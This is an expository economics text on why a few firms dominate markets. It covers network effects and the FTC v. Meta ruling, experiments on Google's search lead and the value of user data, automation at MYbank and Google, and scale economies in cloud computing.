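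If pricing solves the coordination problem, the remaining distortions resemble those of an industry with economies of scale. A single network can be most efficient even without fixed costs, because two networks with 32.5 million users each would be worth only $32.50 to each user, against $65 for a single network of the same quality with all 65 million. But a single network's profits attract entrants, who split the users. In one standard model, the network effects needed to produce a single network are three to four times as strong as those needed to make one efficient. Weyl and White therefore worry more about too many platforms than about too few. They cite a study of video games that found Microsoft's exclusive contracts with game producers fragmented a market led by Sony, making consumers worse off.

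Even a single platform may set its price too high, because it sets the price with undecided buyers in mind, the ones a lower price would win over. Keen gamers, for example, would gain more than these buyers from the additional games that a console with a larger network attracts, but they will buy the console anyway, so the platform ignores that gain. Weyl and White would let the best platform win quickly and then regulate it.

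This argument rules out one source of market power but not another. The newcomer in the example can charge only $24 while the leader's service is a real alternative. Once that service has no users left, the newcomer can charge more, until someone with an even better product offers a similar guarantee.

### Why firms and users coordinate badly

Weyl and White's result holds only if the newcomer has the money to subsidize early users and can recover it later. If it has to borrow, investors must believe that its product is better. Where these conditions fail, the outcome depends on users coordinating among themselves, which Weyl and White are pessimistic about. One of their examples is Esperanto, which is easier to learn than English but has no owner who would profit from paying people to learn it.

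These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the newcomer makes its guarantee, 10 million people believe it, and the rest wait. With 15 million users the service is worth $35, so the newcomer owes each new user $26, or $260 million in total, and it must keep paying for as long as the others wait. Some people will take the money and keep using the leader. Users also differ in how much they value the network, so no single payment suits everyone. Weyl and White propose setting the payment for the average undecided user, but a young firm may not know that amount.

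Evans and Schmalensee's success stories also suggest that coordination is hard. They write that YouTube could well have failed early on, and that Twitter was still losing money in 2017 although it had won its category. Firms with plenty of capital can survive such a period, and Alibaba and Tencent were already very large when they subsidized taxi rides. Pricing is therefore a more reliable way to overcome network effects for a large company entering a new market than for a start-up.

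### The case against Meta

The FTC's case against Meta is a well-known recent test of these ideas. The complaint named "strong network effects" among the barriers that protected Facebook, according to *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe in a market for "personal social networking", and that Meta had kept its monopoly there by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

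In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. Judge James Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, whether or not it had one in 2012. He found that TikTok and YouTube compete in the same market. He decided the case on the boundaries of the market, so he did not have to determine how strong Facebook's network effects are or were.

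Still, the ruling describes how many of the connections in Facebook's network lost their value even though they remained in place. The FTC pointed to the social graph, the map of each user's connections to other people, as the feature that set Meta's apps apart. But friends' posts now account for only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. They mostly watch short videos by strangers, which software picks for them. People post less than they used to, and the friend lists of longtime users are full of people they no longer know.

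TikTok did not need to match other apps' networks of friends, because its software picks videos based on each viewer's interests and a new user can enjoy it without knowing anyone there. By early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month, although fewer than 10% of its users had imported their contacts and its tab for friends' videos took up about 1% of viewing time. TikTok does depend on an indirect network effect, since viewers want videos and creators want viewers. But creators often post the same video on TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, so no one app has exclusive access to them.

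The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. He recruited 6,000 people and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram over four weeks. They cut their use by about two-thirds. Those paid to avoid Instagram moved more time to YouTube than to any other app, followed by Facebook and then TikTok. The experiment is good evidence that the apps compete for spare time, but weaker evidence on network effects, because people can use Instagram less for a month without giving up their friends there.

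Contact between friends has largely moved to private messages, which outnumbered Facebook posts by 63 to 1 as early as 2018. Direct network effects should be strongest in messaging, since a message needs a recipient on the same service. Both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market in dispute, so the ruling does not show whether a better messaging app could draw users away from it. It does show that a network effect protects a firm only while people want what the network provides. The judge also left open whether personal social networking had been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. If it was, Facebook's lead may have been well protected for years before TikTok found a way to compete.

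The FTC announced its appeal of the Meta antitrust decision on January 20, 2026 (Associated Press, *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision*, 2026). Lawyers expected the ruling to be hard to overturn (Koenig, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*, 2026). In August, Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The case was still before the court in October, when the FTC again asked it to reinstate the lawsuit (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

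## Does user data keep a search leader ahead?

TikTok didn't need a network of friends because its software learns what people like from what they watch. A search engine learns from its users in a similar way. If most people who type a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third result up for the next person. This can create a data feedback loop that favors the engine with the most users.

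Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and in 2025 an American court ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals. It is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from user data. Google's results may be better for other reasons, and many of its users have never seriously tried a rival.

### How data can act like a network effect

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two kinds of learning. Across-user learning uses one person's data to improve the product for everyone, as when Google Maps detects traffic from drivers' phones. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person whose data it uses. A thermostat that has learned when you get up is worth more to you than a new one, but your neighbor gains nothing from what it learned.

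Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows over time, but no network effect. A rival maker of smart thermostats, for example, can still compete on equal terms for first-time buyers.

Across-user learning favors the firm with the most users, but unlike in the messaging example, those users don't have to switch together. Someone choosing between two map apps only has to compare how good each one is today. The leader's data give it a better product, but a rival can make up for that with a lower price or a better design.

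In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete for the same users year after year, and the firm that wins them one year has a better product the next. Suppose it costs either firm $5 a year to serve a user. The leader has learned all it can from data, and its product is worth $20 a year. The entrant has a better algorithm but no data, so its product is worth $16 now and would be worth $23 after a year of serving everyone. The leader can cut its price to $5, which leaves each user a gain of $15. To match that, the entrant must charge $1 and lose $4 a user. From the second year it can charge $8 and earn $3 a user, more than recovering its loss by the end of the third year. The leader can therefore lose its users despite having more data, because the entrant has more left to learn.

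In this basic version of the model, competition always selects the firm that is best for society, but the entrant needs investors to cover its first year. Undercutting the leader is also harder in search because the leader already charges users nothing, so a rival has to pay them. Microsoft does this on a small scale, with rewards worth up to $10 a month for using its search engine, Bing.

Hagiu and Wright find two situations in which data do create a true network effect. In the first, a product improves while people are committed to it, so someone buying a year's subscription has to guess how many others will subscribe. In the second, both kinds of learning occur together. An engine that has learned your habits is hard to leave, so you want to start with the one that will keep improving, which is the one you expect everybody else to use. They conclude that Google probably benefits from a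 network effect, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free, and that users' expectations could therefore keep a worse engine in front. In *Data-enabled learning*, however, they consider such effects usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock users in.

### What makes a data advantage last

A leader's advantage from user data depends heavily on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose data can add at most $10 to the value of a map app, and the leader has learned from 100 million users and a rival from 10 million. If the value rises in proportion to the number of users, the leader's data add $10 and the rival's add $1, a gap of $9. If the first 10 million users already provide $9 of the $10, the gap is only $1. Smart thermostats are like the second case because they learn a household's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first to make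 them, now has strong competitors.

Rare cases can keep the returns to more data from diminishing. A driver-assistance system may need only a moderate amount of driving data to be right 90% of the time and vastly more to reach 99.99%, but the last few percent decide whether it is safe. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give unusual search queries as another example.

Data also protects a leader less if it goes out of date quickly, because the leader must then keep collecting it, as a newcomer does. Rivals may be able to buy a substitute for the data. Dozens of firms make spam filters, and they can get user data cheaply. Rivals can also copy an improvement they can see, such as a rearranged menu, without the data behind it.

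Theory therefore doesn't settle whether user data keeps Google ahead. That depends on how quickly the returns to search data diminish and how much users care about the resulting difference in quality.

### Paying people to try Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to find out why people use Google. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who had one clear habitual search engine and kept the extension for two months, about 96% of whom used Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

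| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 40% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 22% |

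When the researchers asked people to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing. If people stayed with Google because changing a setting was too much trouble, far more would have switched once someone walked them through it.

Money had a much larger effect. During the two weeks, Bing's share of searches was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people evidently had only a slight preference for Google, while others would not switch even for $25.

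Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched. When the payment stopped, 33% of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. They had the same free choice as the active-choice group, and the only difference was that they had used Bing for two weeks. In a later survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The few Bing users in the study did not change their minds similarly after trying Google, which suggests that they already knew what Google was like.

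The default-change group shows the effect of inattention. Four in five accepted the $10, and two months later they were still doing 46% of their searches on Bing without being paid. When asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these results, in which people choose between Google and Bing according to how good each seems and how much trouble it is to switch, but some never consider the choice. The estimated cost of switching is less than a cent, while 34% of users never reconsider their default. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after trying it. That 21-cent drop is enough to change the choice of the many people who are almost indifferent.

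If everyone paid attention, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%. Attention and effortless switching alone would leave Google's share about the same. Correcting beliefs about quality alone would cut it by 9 percentage points, and all three changes together would cut it by 13. The combined effect is larger because Google is most people's default and they would choose it anyway because they underrate Bing, so removing one reason leaves the other.

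Google would still have 76% of the market, and some of its users strongly prefer it. If every browser came with Bing as the default, Google would lose 39 percentage points of market share, but the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back.

The sample limits these results. It excludes phones, where switching may be harder. People who take surveys for money may also respond to a $1 offer more readily than others. Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit formed over years of using Google.

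The researchers have ties to both companies. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft also supplied Bing's search logs but had no right to review the paper, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, a University of Chicago online publication. The findings do not obviously serve either company, since Microsoft benefits from the finding that Google's users underrate Bing and Google benefits from the finding that its data would do little for Bing. The team registered its plan for analyzing the experiment before collecting the data.

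### How much would Google's data improve Bing?

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to estimate how more data would affect its results. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. Comparing common queries with rare ones would be misleading because common queries, such as "facebook.com", are also easier. The researchers therefore followed 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's records for the previous year, tracking each for a year as searches accumulated.

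People's clicking can change for reasons unrelated to the search engine's learning. For example, people who look up a news event late may only want to check a date. To exclude such changes, the researchers counted only the gains that came from Bing changing its top result.

Their estimates imply that the click-through rate rises by roughly half a percentage point each time the number of past searches for a term doubles, so each further half point takes about twice as much new data as the one before. With access to Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

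Another part of the experiment suggests that users would hardly react to such a gain. For half of the Google users offered $10, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without telling them. Clicks on the top result fell by 15 points, about twelve times the gain that Google's data would bring, and these users rated Bing lower than the other half did. Yet Bing's market share among those who had accepted the offer fell by only 3.4 points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. Even if it were 9, a change in clicks one-twelfth as large would shift market share by less than one point. In the model, giving Bing all of Google's click and query data leaves Google's share unchanged at 88.9%.

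Allcott and colleagues call this analysis more speculative than the rest of their findings. It assumes that more data affect clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order. It also relies on new search terms, few of which become very popular, so the estimate for common queries is an extrapolation. The reversal test covered only people who had agreed to use Bing for $10, and those who refused may be the ones who care most about good results.

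### Why other studies find larger returns

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using amounts of its data ranging from all of it to a thousandth. More than 500 people recruited online and two research assistants rated a sample of these results, along with results from Google and Bing for the same queries, without knowing which engine had produced them.

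For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and raters found them about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient.

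Cliqz already had a partial substitute for users of its own. Its browser and Firefox extension anonymously recorded what people searched for and clicked on at any search engine, including Google. These data were evidently not enough for rare queries, and shortly after the experiment Cliqz announced that it was closing.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied a different advantage of size, using about 80 million Yahoo searches from the summer of 2010. Results for a search term improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about those people. A click on a gardening site after a search for "jaguar" is more informative if the engine knows whether the person usually reads about plants, animals or cars. An estimate that counts only the number of searches may therefore understate what a large firm gains from its data. Any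 understatement would be smaller if an engine makes little use of personal histories. Klein and colleagues cite research on German users that found Google often adapted its results to the region but rarely to the person.

*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment by a technology company in China with about 100 million monthly users of its search suggestions. The company paid for access to the market leader's autocomplete suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types, and mixed them with its own. To test what it gained from them, it removed the leader's suggestions for half of 2.3 million users for 108 days. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average. The loss was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% in the last few, apparently because the company's own data built up once it stopped relying on the leader's.

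The effect on the search results was smaller. The researchers estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top result by 1.85%, so a 4.6% fall reduces them by a little under 1%. The leader's suggestions depend on both its data and its algorithm, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

These studies disagree less when their results are compared on the same measure. Allcott and colleagues estimate that going from 1 past search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points, and they interpret Schäfer and Sapi's results as showing a gain of 3 to 5 points. For an increase from 300 searches to 1,900, they estimate a gain of 1.5 points, compared with about 2 points in research by He and colleagues on two large search engines in 2017. Allcott and colleagues' study is the most skeptical about data sharing, but by these measures it does not find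 unusually low returns to data.

A larger difference is that the studies examined different rivals, and data are a much higher barrier for a start-up than for Microsoft. Allcott and colleagues estimate that an engine receiving a query for the first time is 6.1 points behind one that has received it 5,000 times. Bing, which already has a great deal of data, would gain only 1.3 points on average from Google's. The ratings collected by Klein and colleagues are consistent with this, since Bing's results were only somewhat worse for rare queries than for popular ones, while Cliqz's were far worse.

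How rare a query is also depends on the size of the search engine. The rarest queries in the Cliqz study came up about once a week among its small group of users, but Google would have seen many of them far more often. At Bing, about 39% of searches were for queries typed fewer than 100 times in a year. The 74% figure therefore describes the problem for a very small engine, and a larger one has fewer gaps to fill.

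### How much of Google's lead comes from data?

Only Allcott and colleagues measured how users move between engines, so only their results can separate the causes of Google's lead. Google's share on American desktops is about 78 points above Bing's. If users were fully attentive, judged both engines correctly and could switch without effort, the gap would be about 52 points. Roughly a third of the lead therefore comes from habit and misjudgment, and the rest from people preferring Google once they know both engines. Sharing Google's data as well would lower its share by less than another half point.

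The two-thirds credited to quality is whatever the model's other factors do not explain. It includes Google's brand and features, and perhaps users' familiarity with Google, which two weeks with Bing could not match. It may also include some benefits of past data. Search engines use past searches both to rank results for a particular query and to improve their algorithms. The Cliqz experiment held the algorithm fixed, so it left out the gains from improving it.

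Klein and colleagues give data a larger role but don't quantify it. In their study, the engines differ in quality because of rare queries, and data explain at least part of the gap on those queries. They suggest that a moderate gap in quality could produce an enormous gap in market share, because search is free and users have little reason to choose the second-best engine. That would require users to notice the gap and switch, but few people left Bing when Allcott and colleagues made its results much worse. According to the 2024 ruling that found Google to be a monopolist, Google's own experiments also suggest that a significant drop in quality would not cost it much revenue.

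The other two studies measured clicks rather than market share. The Chinese experiment implies that a firm with many users can make up for part of a leader's data advantage within months. Schäfer and Sapi's results imply that the advantage is harder to make up for if it comes from data about individual users.

In February 2023 Microsoft greatly improved Bing's technology by building ChatGPT into it, yet search engines' worldwide market shares hardly changed through September 2024. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that better algorithms do not make up for having less data. The payment experiment suggests a simpler reason, that people who never open Bing cannot find out that it has improved.

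## How does automating its operations help a large firm?

If Bing's share of searches doubled, Microsoft would need more servers but hardly any more staff, because software answers the queries. A bank that doubled its borrowers traditionally had to hire many more loan officers and more managers to supervise them, but a bank with automated operations can avoid most of that hiring.

### Iansiti and Lakhani's claim

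Harvard Business School professors Iansiti and Lakhani argue in *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020) that software-run operations remove limits that have held companies back for centuries. They write that a traditional firm's costs fall as it grows, but only up to a point, because it has to recruit, train and coordinate more people, and the added complexity eventually raises costs and worsens service.

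One argument is that software removes limits on a firm's scale, scope and learning. An automated ordering system is no harder to manage when more customers use it. Software can also widen a firm's scope, the range of things it does well. Someone who is good at selling fishing rods may be bad at selling baby clothes, but Amazon's recommendation software handles both, and it can use a customer's taste in books to suggest clothes. The software also learns, because every purchase gives it data that can improve its next suggestion.

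Learning of this kind is a data feedback loop, which a firm can have with or without automation. Only the claim about scale and scope concerns automation, and its importance depends on how much complexity raises a large firm's costs. Bain doubted that management costs rise much with size. If he was right, automation still saves wages, but it removes a smaller obstacle to growth than Iansiti and Lakhani suppose.

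### How MYbank lends without loan officers

One of Iansiti and Lakhani's main examples is Ant Financial, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay. Ant owns 30% of MYbank, an online bank that opened in 2015 and lends to small businesses. A loan goes through four steps:

1. A shopkeeper fills in an application on a phone, which takes about three minutes.
2. Software looks at the shop's payment records, including its monthly sales and how it has repaid past debts, and weighs more than 3,000 variables.
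3. The software approves or refuses the loan in about a second.
4. If it approves, the money arrives almost at once. No employee has looked at the application.

MYbank put its operating cost at about 3 yuan a loan, against 2,000 yuan at traditional banks, according to Fortune (2019). On a loan of 20,000 yuan, operating costs therefore come to 0.015% of the amount lent at MYbank and 10% at a traditional bank, before funding costs and defaults. This is why small loans make sense for MYbank when they don't for a bank with loan officers. In its first four years MYbank lent 2 trillion yuan to nearly 16 million small companies, and about 1% of the lending went into default, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jack Ma’s US$290 billion loan machine at MYbank is changing Chinese banking*.

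The cost figures come from MYbank itself, and the 3 yuan probably leaves out most of the cost of creating the software. Zhang and Woo of Reuters found that the bank had about 300 employees, half of them technicians. The technicians' pay is much the same whether the bank makes a thousand loans in a day or a million.

### When does automation pay?

Automation turns marginal cost into fixed cost. Suppose a firm can either serve each customer manually for $10 a year, most of it staff time, or spend $50 million a year writing and maintaining software that serves each customer for $1.

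| Customers | Manual service: cost per customer | Automated service: cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | $51 |
| 5.6 million | $10 | about $10 |
| 10 million | $10 | $6 |
| 50 million | $10 | $2 |

Suppose automation software costs a firm $50 million a year and cuts the annual cost of serving each customer from $10 to $1. The software pays for itself once the firm has about 5.6 million customers ($50 million ÷ $9). A leader with 50 million customers spends $2 on each, including the software, and saves $400 million a year. A rival with one million customers would spend $51 on each if it automated, so it does better to keep doing the work manually for $10.

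The leader can charge $9, a price at which the manual rival loses money, and still earn $7 a customer. But it can't charge $15 for long, because a manual firm has almost no fixed cost. Such a firm can enter with a few thousand customers, charge $12 and leave without much loss if the leader cuts its price. Manual service therefore limits the leader's price. As long as customers find manual service just as good, automation can make the leader very profitable without leaving customers worse off than before. Search has no such limit, because no staff could answer billions of queries by hand.

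A market of 50 million customers can support up to eight automated firms at a price of $9 and up to four at $5.

### How Google limits manual work

At Google, software engineers called site reliability engineers keep services such as search running. The introduction to Google's book on site reliability engineering, published by O'Reilly, explains that when a service succeeds, its traffic grows, and a traditional operations team has to hire more people to do the same tasks over and over.

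Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines toil as manual, repetitive work that a machine could do, that leaves no lasting improvement, and that grows in proportion to the service. Restarting a crashed program by hand is toil, while fixing the fault that makes it crash is engineering. Google's rule is that toil should take less than half of each engineer's time, averaged over a few quarters or a year. The rest goes to engineering, much of which reduces future toil.

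A team of ten that works 400 hours a week shows why Google limits toil to half of its engineers' time. In Google's surveys, toil takes up about 33% of engineers' time on average, which is about 130 hours a week for this team. If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, toil rises to about 260 hours, and the team must automate at least 60 of them to get back within the limit. If it doesn't, and traffic doubles again, toil reaches about 530 hours, more than the whole team works in a week. A team that keeps automating can handle the same growth with the same ten people. The same methods let one administrator look after many more servers in a data center, and AI developers are now automating part of their own research.

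Some operations work does not depend on traffic. A service with a thousand users needs someone on call at night just as much as one with a billion. Google's engineers typically spend one week of each rotation as the main person on call for emergencies and another as the backup, so in a team of eight, on-call duty takes at least 25% of their time. If eight engineers cost $2 million a year, that is $2 per customer for a firm with one million customers and 4 cents per customer for a firm with 50 million.

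Google's experience fits a milder version of Iansiti and Lakhani's claim. By Google's account, an ideally designed service could grow tenfold with no extra work beyond one-time efforts to add capacity. But even at Google, one of the world's most automated companies, engineers spend a third of their time on toil (repetitive manual work), and some report spending 80%. Automation lets a firm grow further before staffing limits it, but the firm has to keep working to maintain that gain.

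### Do large firms gain more from technology?

Case studies of successful companies can't show whether automation generally favors large firms. Iansiti and Lakhani also advise big companies for a living, and firms that automated and failed make less attractive examples. Two studies using data on many firms give a better test.

In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) used French firms' records of hardware and software spending from 1995 to 2007. They found that information technology made up a greater share of costs at large firms than at small firms in the same industry. According to a 2020 presentation of the study, 17% of firms with 20 to 50 employees invested in software in 2006, compared with 58% of firms with more than 5,000.

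The researchers explain this by the difficulty of coordinating a large firm. The owner of one shop can see what is on the shelves, but a chain with 500 shops needs a system to track its stock, suppliers and accounts. Software is therefore worth more to a larger firm. Their 2020 estimates imply that a firm ten times as large as another uses about twice as much IT relative to its labor and other equipment.

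Cheaper IT therefore helps large firms most. The price of IT in France, relative to other inputs, fell by about 63% between 1990 and 2007. In the model that Lashkari and colleagues fitted to their data, this fall alone raises the share of sales going to the top 1% of firms in an industry by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an actual rise of 8.1 points. For the top 5% of firms, the model gives a rise of 2.7 points, compared with an actual rise of 6.4. When they used a standard model instead, in which large and small firms use IT in the same proportions, the gain for the top 1% was only 3 points. They conclude that falling IT prices explain around half of the rise in concentration. This estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened if IT prices had not fallen.

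*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2025) examines industrial robots in 12 groups of American industries, mostly in manufacturing, from 2007 to 2018. When an industry's number of robots per worker rose tenfold, the share of sales going to the largest 1% of its listed firms rose by about 5 percentage points, from an average of about 31%. Those firms' share of employment hardly changed, as one would expect if they were expanding with machines instead of people.

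Another factor, such as a sudden improvement in an industry's technology, could have increased both robot use and concentration. To reduce this risk, Firooz and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of American robot use that they could predict from earlier robot use in the same industries in five European countries. The link with sales became stronger, at about 9 points, and the link with employment stayed insignificant. But an event that affected an industry worldwide could still distort the result, and 12 industries are a small sample. Firooz and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence that robots cause concentration.

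Their explanation is similar to the break-even example. Using robots has a fixed annual cost, so only firms that produce a lot find it worthwhile. Between 2016 and 2018, 5.1% of the largest 1% of American firms used robots, compared with 1.7% of firms somewhat above the middle in size. In their model, the 40% fall in the relative price of robots over two decades accounts for about 49% of the rise in sales concentration in manufacturing and about 25% of the widening gap between sales concentration and employment concentration.

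When robots get cheaper, costs fall at the firms that already use them, which are mostly large, and some medium-sized firms start using them too. In the model, the gain to large firms has so far been the stronger effect, so concentration has risen. If robots became cheap enough for most firms, medium-sized ones would win back sales from the leaders and concentration could fall.

These findings concern firm size, and neither study measured whether automation gives large firms more market power. Lashkari and colleagues assume that every firm sets its price the same percentage above cost, so large firms in their model sell more without gaining any power over price. Firooz and colleagues assume that larger firms lose fewer customers when they raise prices and therefore charge higher markups. In their model, automation raises both efficiency and the average markup. They find that society would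 still gain from a small robot subsidy, about 0.64% of the robots' value, because it would move production to the most efficient firms. Determining whether automation harms customers requires looking at prices in a particular market.

### Does AI follow the same pattern?

Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small firms used it in 2025 (OECD, 2026). Part of this gap could arise because large firms are more common in industries that suit AI. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) therefore compares similar firms, using official survey data from 15 countries for 2017 to 2023. Large firms were still 20 percentage points more likely than small ones to use AI, and the gap ranged from 5 to 37 points across countries.

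Firms that used AI were also more productive, by 7.7% in France and 31% in Belgium. But once Calvino and colleagues accounted for workers' skills and each firm's other digital technology, the advantage remained statistically significant in only two of ten countries. The firms that adopted AI seem to have already been well run, with good systems. The data end before most businesses had tried generative AI, so later data may show larger gains.

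More recent surveys suggest that most use is still shallow. A European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms found that around 70% used AI in 2025 but only 7% called their use significant (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and also found that about 70% of firms used AI, but the firms reported that it had made little difference over the previous three years. None of these surveys tracked market shares, so they are evidence of which firms are best placed to gain from AI, but they don't show that AI has concentrated any market.

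### Can rivals buy or copy the same tools?

In the break-even example, the leader's advantage assumes that each firm has to write its own software. Suppose instead a software company spends the $50 million a year and sells the service to 25 small firms with one million customers each. It covers its costs by charging $3 a customer. Each small firm now pays $3 instead of $10, so the leader's advantage shrinks from $8 to $1.

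Companies can buy much automation ready-made. They have bought systems for managing stock, purchasing and accounts since the early 1990s, and by 2001 more than 40% of American businesses with revenue above $1 billion had one. Large firms may still benefit more from such a system, as Lashkari and colleagues found, but no firm can use it to get ahead of competitors of its own size. Google has also published its methods. A second Google book has another chapter called *Eliminating Toil*, which advises other organizations to set their own limit on manual work.

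In some of Iansiti and Lakhani's own cases, rivals at least partly caught up with the leader. Walmart responded to Amazon by buying online retailers and signing a deal with Microsoft for cloud computing and AI tools. Its online sales grew by almost 50% in 2018. In China, Tencent and the insurer Ping An offered small-business loans similar to MYbank's. China Construction Bank, the country's second-largest lender, introduced an app that processes applications for loans of up to 5 million yuan in two minutes. Its small-business lending grew by 51% in 2018, more than twice as fast as the industry's.

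These imitators were all very large companies with enough customers to justify the fixed cost, so a small bank might not have been able to do the same. Still, their success shows that an automated leader can face several automated competitors, which is usually enough to keep prices down.

Automation is harder to copy when it depends on something that rivals can't buy. MYbank's software judges borrowers partly by their payments through Alipay, which had 900 million users in China, according to the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation (IFC, 2020). A bank with identical software but no payment records would make worse decisions about shops with no credit history. MYbank's advantage over such a bank comes from its data rather than from the automation that keeps its cost per loan low.

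Reorganizing a company can also take longer than buying software. Iansiti and Lakhani argue that an established firm can't catch up by adding a digital department, because it has to rebuild how it gathers information and makes decisions. Calvino and colleagues support this argument with their finding that skills and existing systems explain much of the productivity gap between firms that use AI and firms that don't. A leader may therefore keep its advantage for some years after rivals can buy the same tools.

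AI may make it easier for smaller firms to catch up. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) suggests that AI can let small teams do work that once needed many skilled people, which would lower the size a firm needs to be efficient. If AI reduced the fixed cost in the break-even example from $50 million a year to $500,000, a rival with one million customers would spend $1.50 per customer and the leader $1.01. The OECD note also warns that large firms are better able to absorb the initial cost of adopting and integrating AI. AI's effect on a market therefore depends on how much of that initial cost remains.

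### How to tell automation from network effects

Automation and network effects predict different things when something in the market changes.

| What happens | If the lead comes from automation | If the lead comes from a network effect |
|---|---|---|
| The leader gains customers | Its cost per customer falls, and sales grow much faster than staff | Its product becomes more useful to each user, even if its costs and staffing per user stay the same |
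| A small rival offers the same quality at the same price | Customers will buy from it, though it may lose money | Users stay away until enough others have joined |
| A software company sells the leader's tools to everyone | The lead shrinks | The lead remains |
| The leader loses a tenth of its customers | The others notice no difference, and in the break-even example the cost per customer rises from $2 to $2.11 | The product gets worse for the others, and some may leave too |
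| The law makes competing services connect with each other | Little changes | The lead shrinks, because the rival's users can reach the leader's |

Firooz and colleagues' findings match the first row for automation, since the largest manufacturers' share of sales rose with robot use while their share of employment did not. Staff numbers can mislead, however, because a platform that hands its content moderation to a contractor will look more automated even though people are doing as much of the work as before.

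A company can also benefit from automation in one part of its business and from network effects in another. Ant's advantage in lending appears to come from automation, because other large companies soon offered loans that were almost as quick. Alipay appears to benefit from a network effect because it links shops and customers, as a credit card does. A bank that copied Alipay's software perfectly would still have to persuade both groups to join.

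## Why do a few firms dominate cloud computing?

A cloud provider must buy more servers as it gains customers, but it can reuse the software it writes to run them for every new customer at little extra cost. Savings on hardware are a good explanation for why companies gave up their own server rooms, but a much weaker one for why so many of those companies rent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google.

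### What a very large data center saved in 2006

To explain why renting out computers had become a good business, *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009) used estimates by the engineer James Hamilton of what data centers of two sizes paid in 2006.

| | Medium-sized center (about 1,000 servers) | Very large center (about 50,000 servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth, per megabit per second each month | $95 | $13 |
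| Storage, per gigabyte each month | $2.20 | $0.40 |
| Servers per administrator | about 140 | more than 1,000 |

The very large center paid about one seventh as much for bandwidth and less than a fifth as much for storage. Armbrust and colleagues concluded that a provider of that size could charge less than a medium-sized company spent on its own computers and still make a good profit. They predicted that the market might end up with a handful of providers, as chipmaking did once a production line cost more than $3 billion. Other estimates they cite put the price advantage at three to five times rather than five to seven. Google, Microsoft and AWS helped fund their laboratory at Berkeley.

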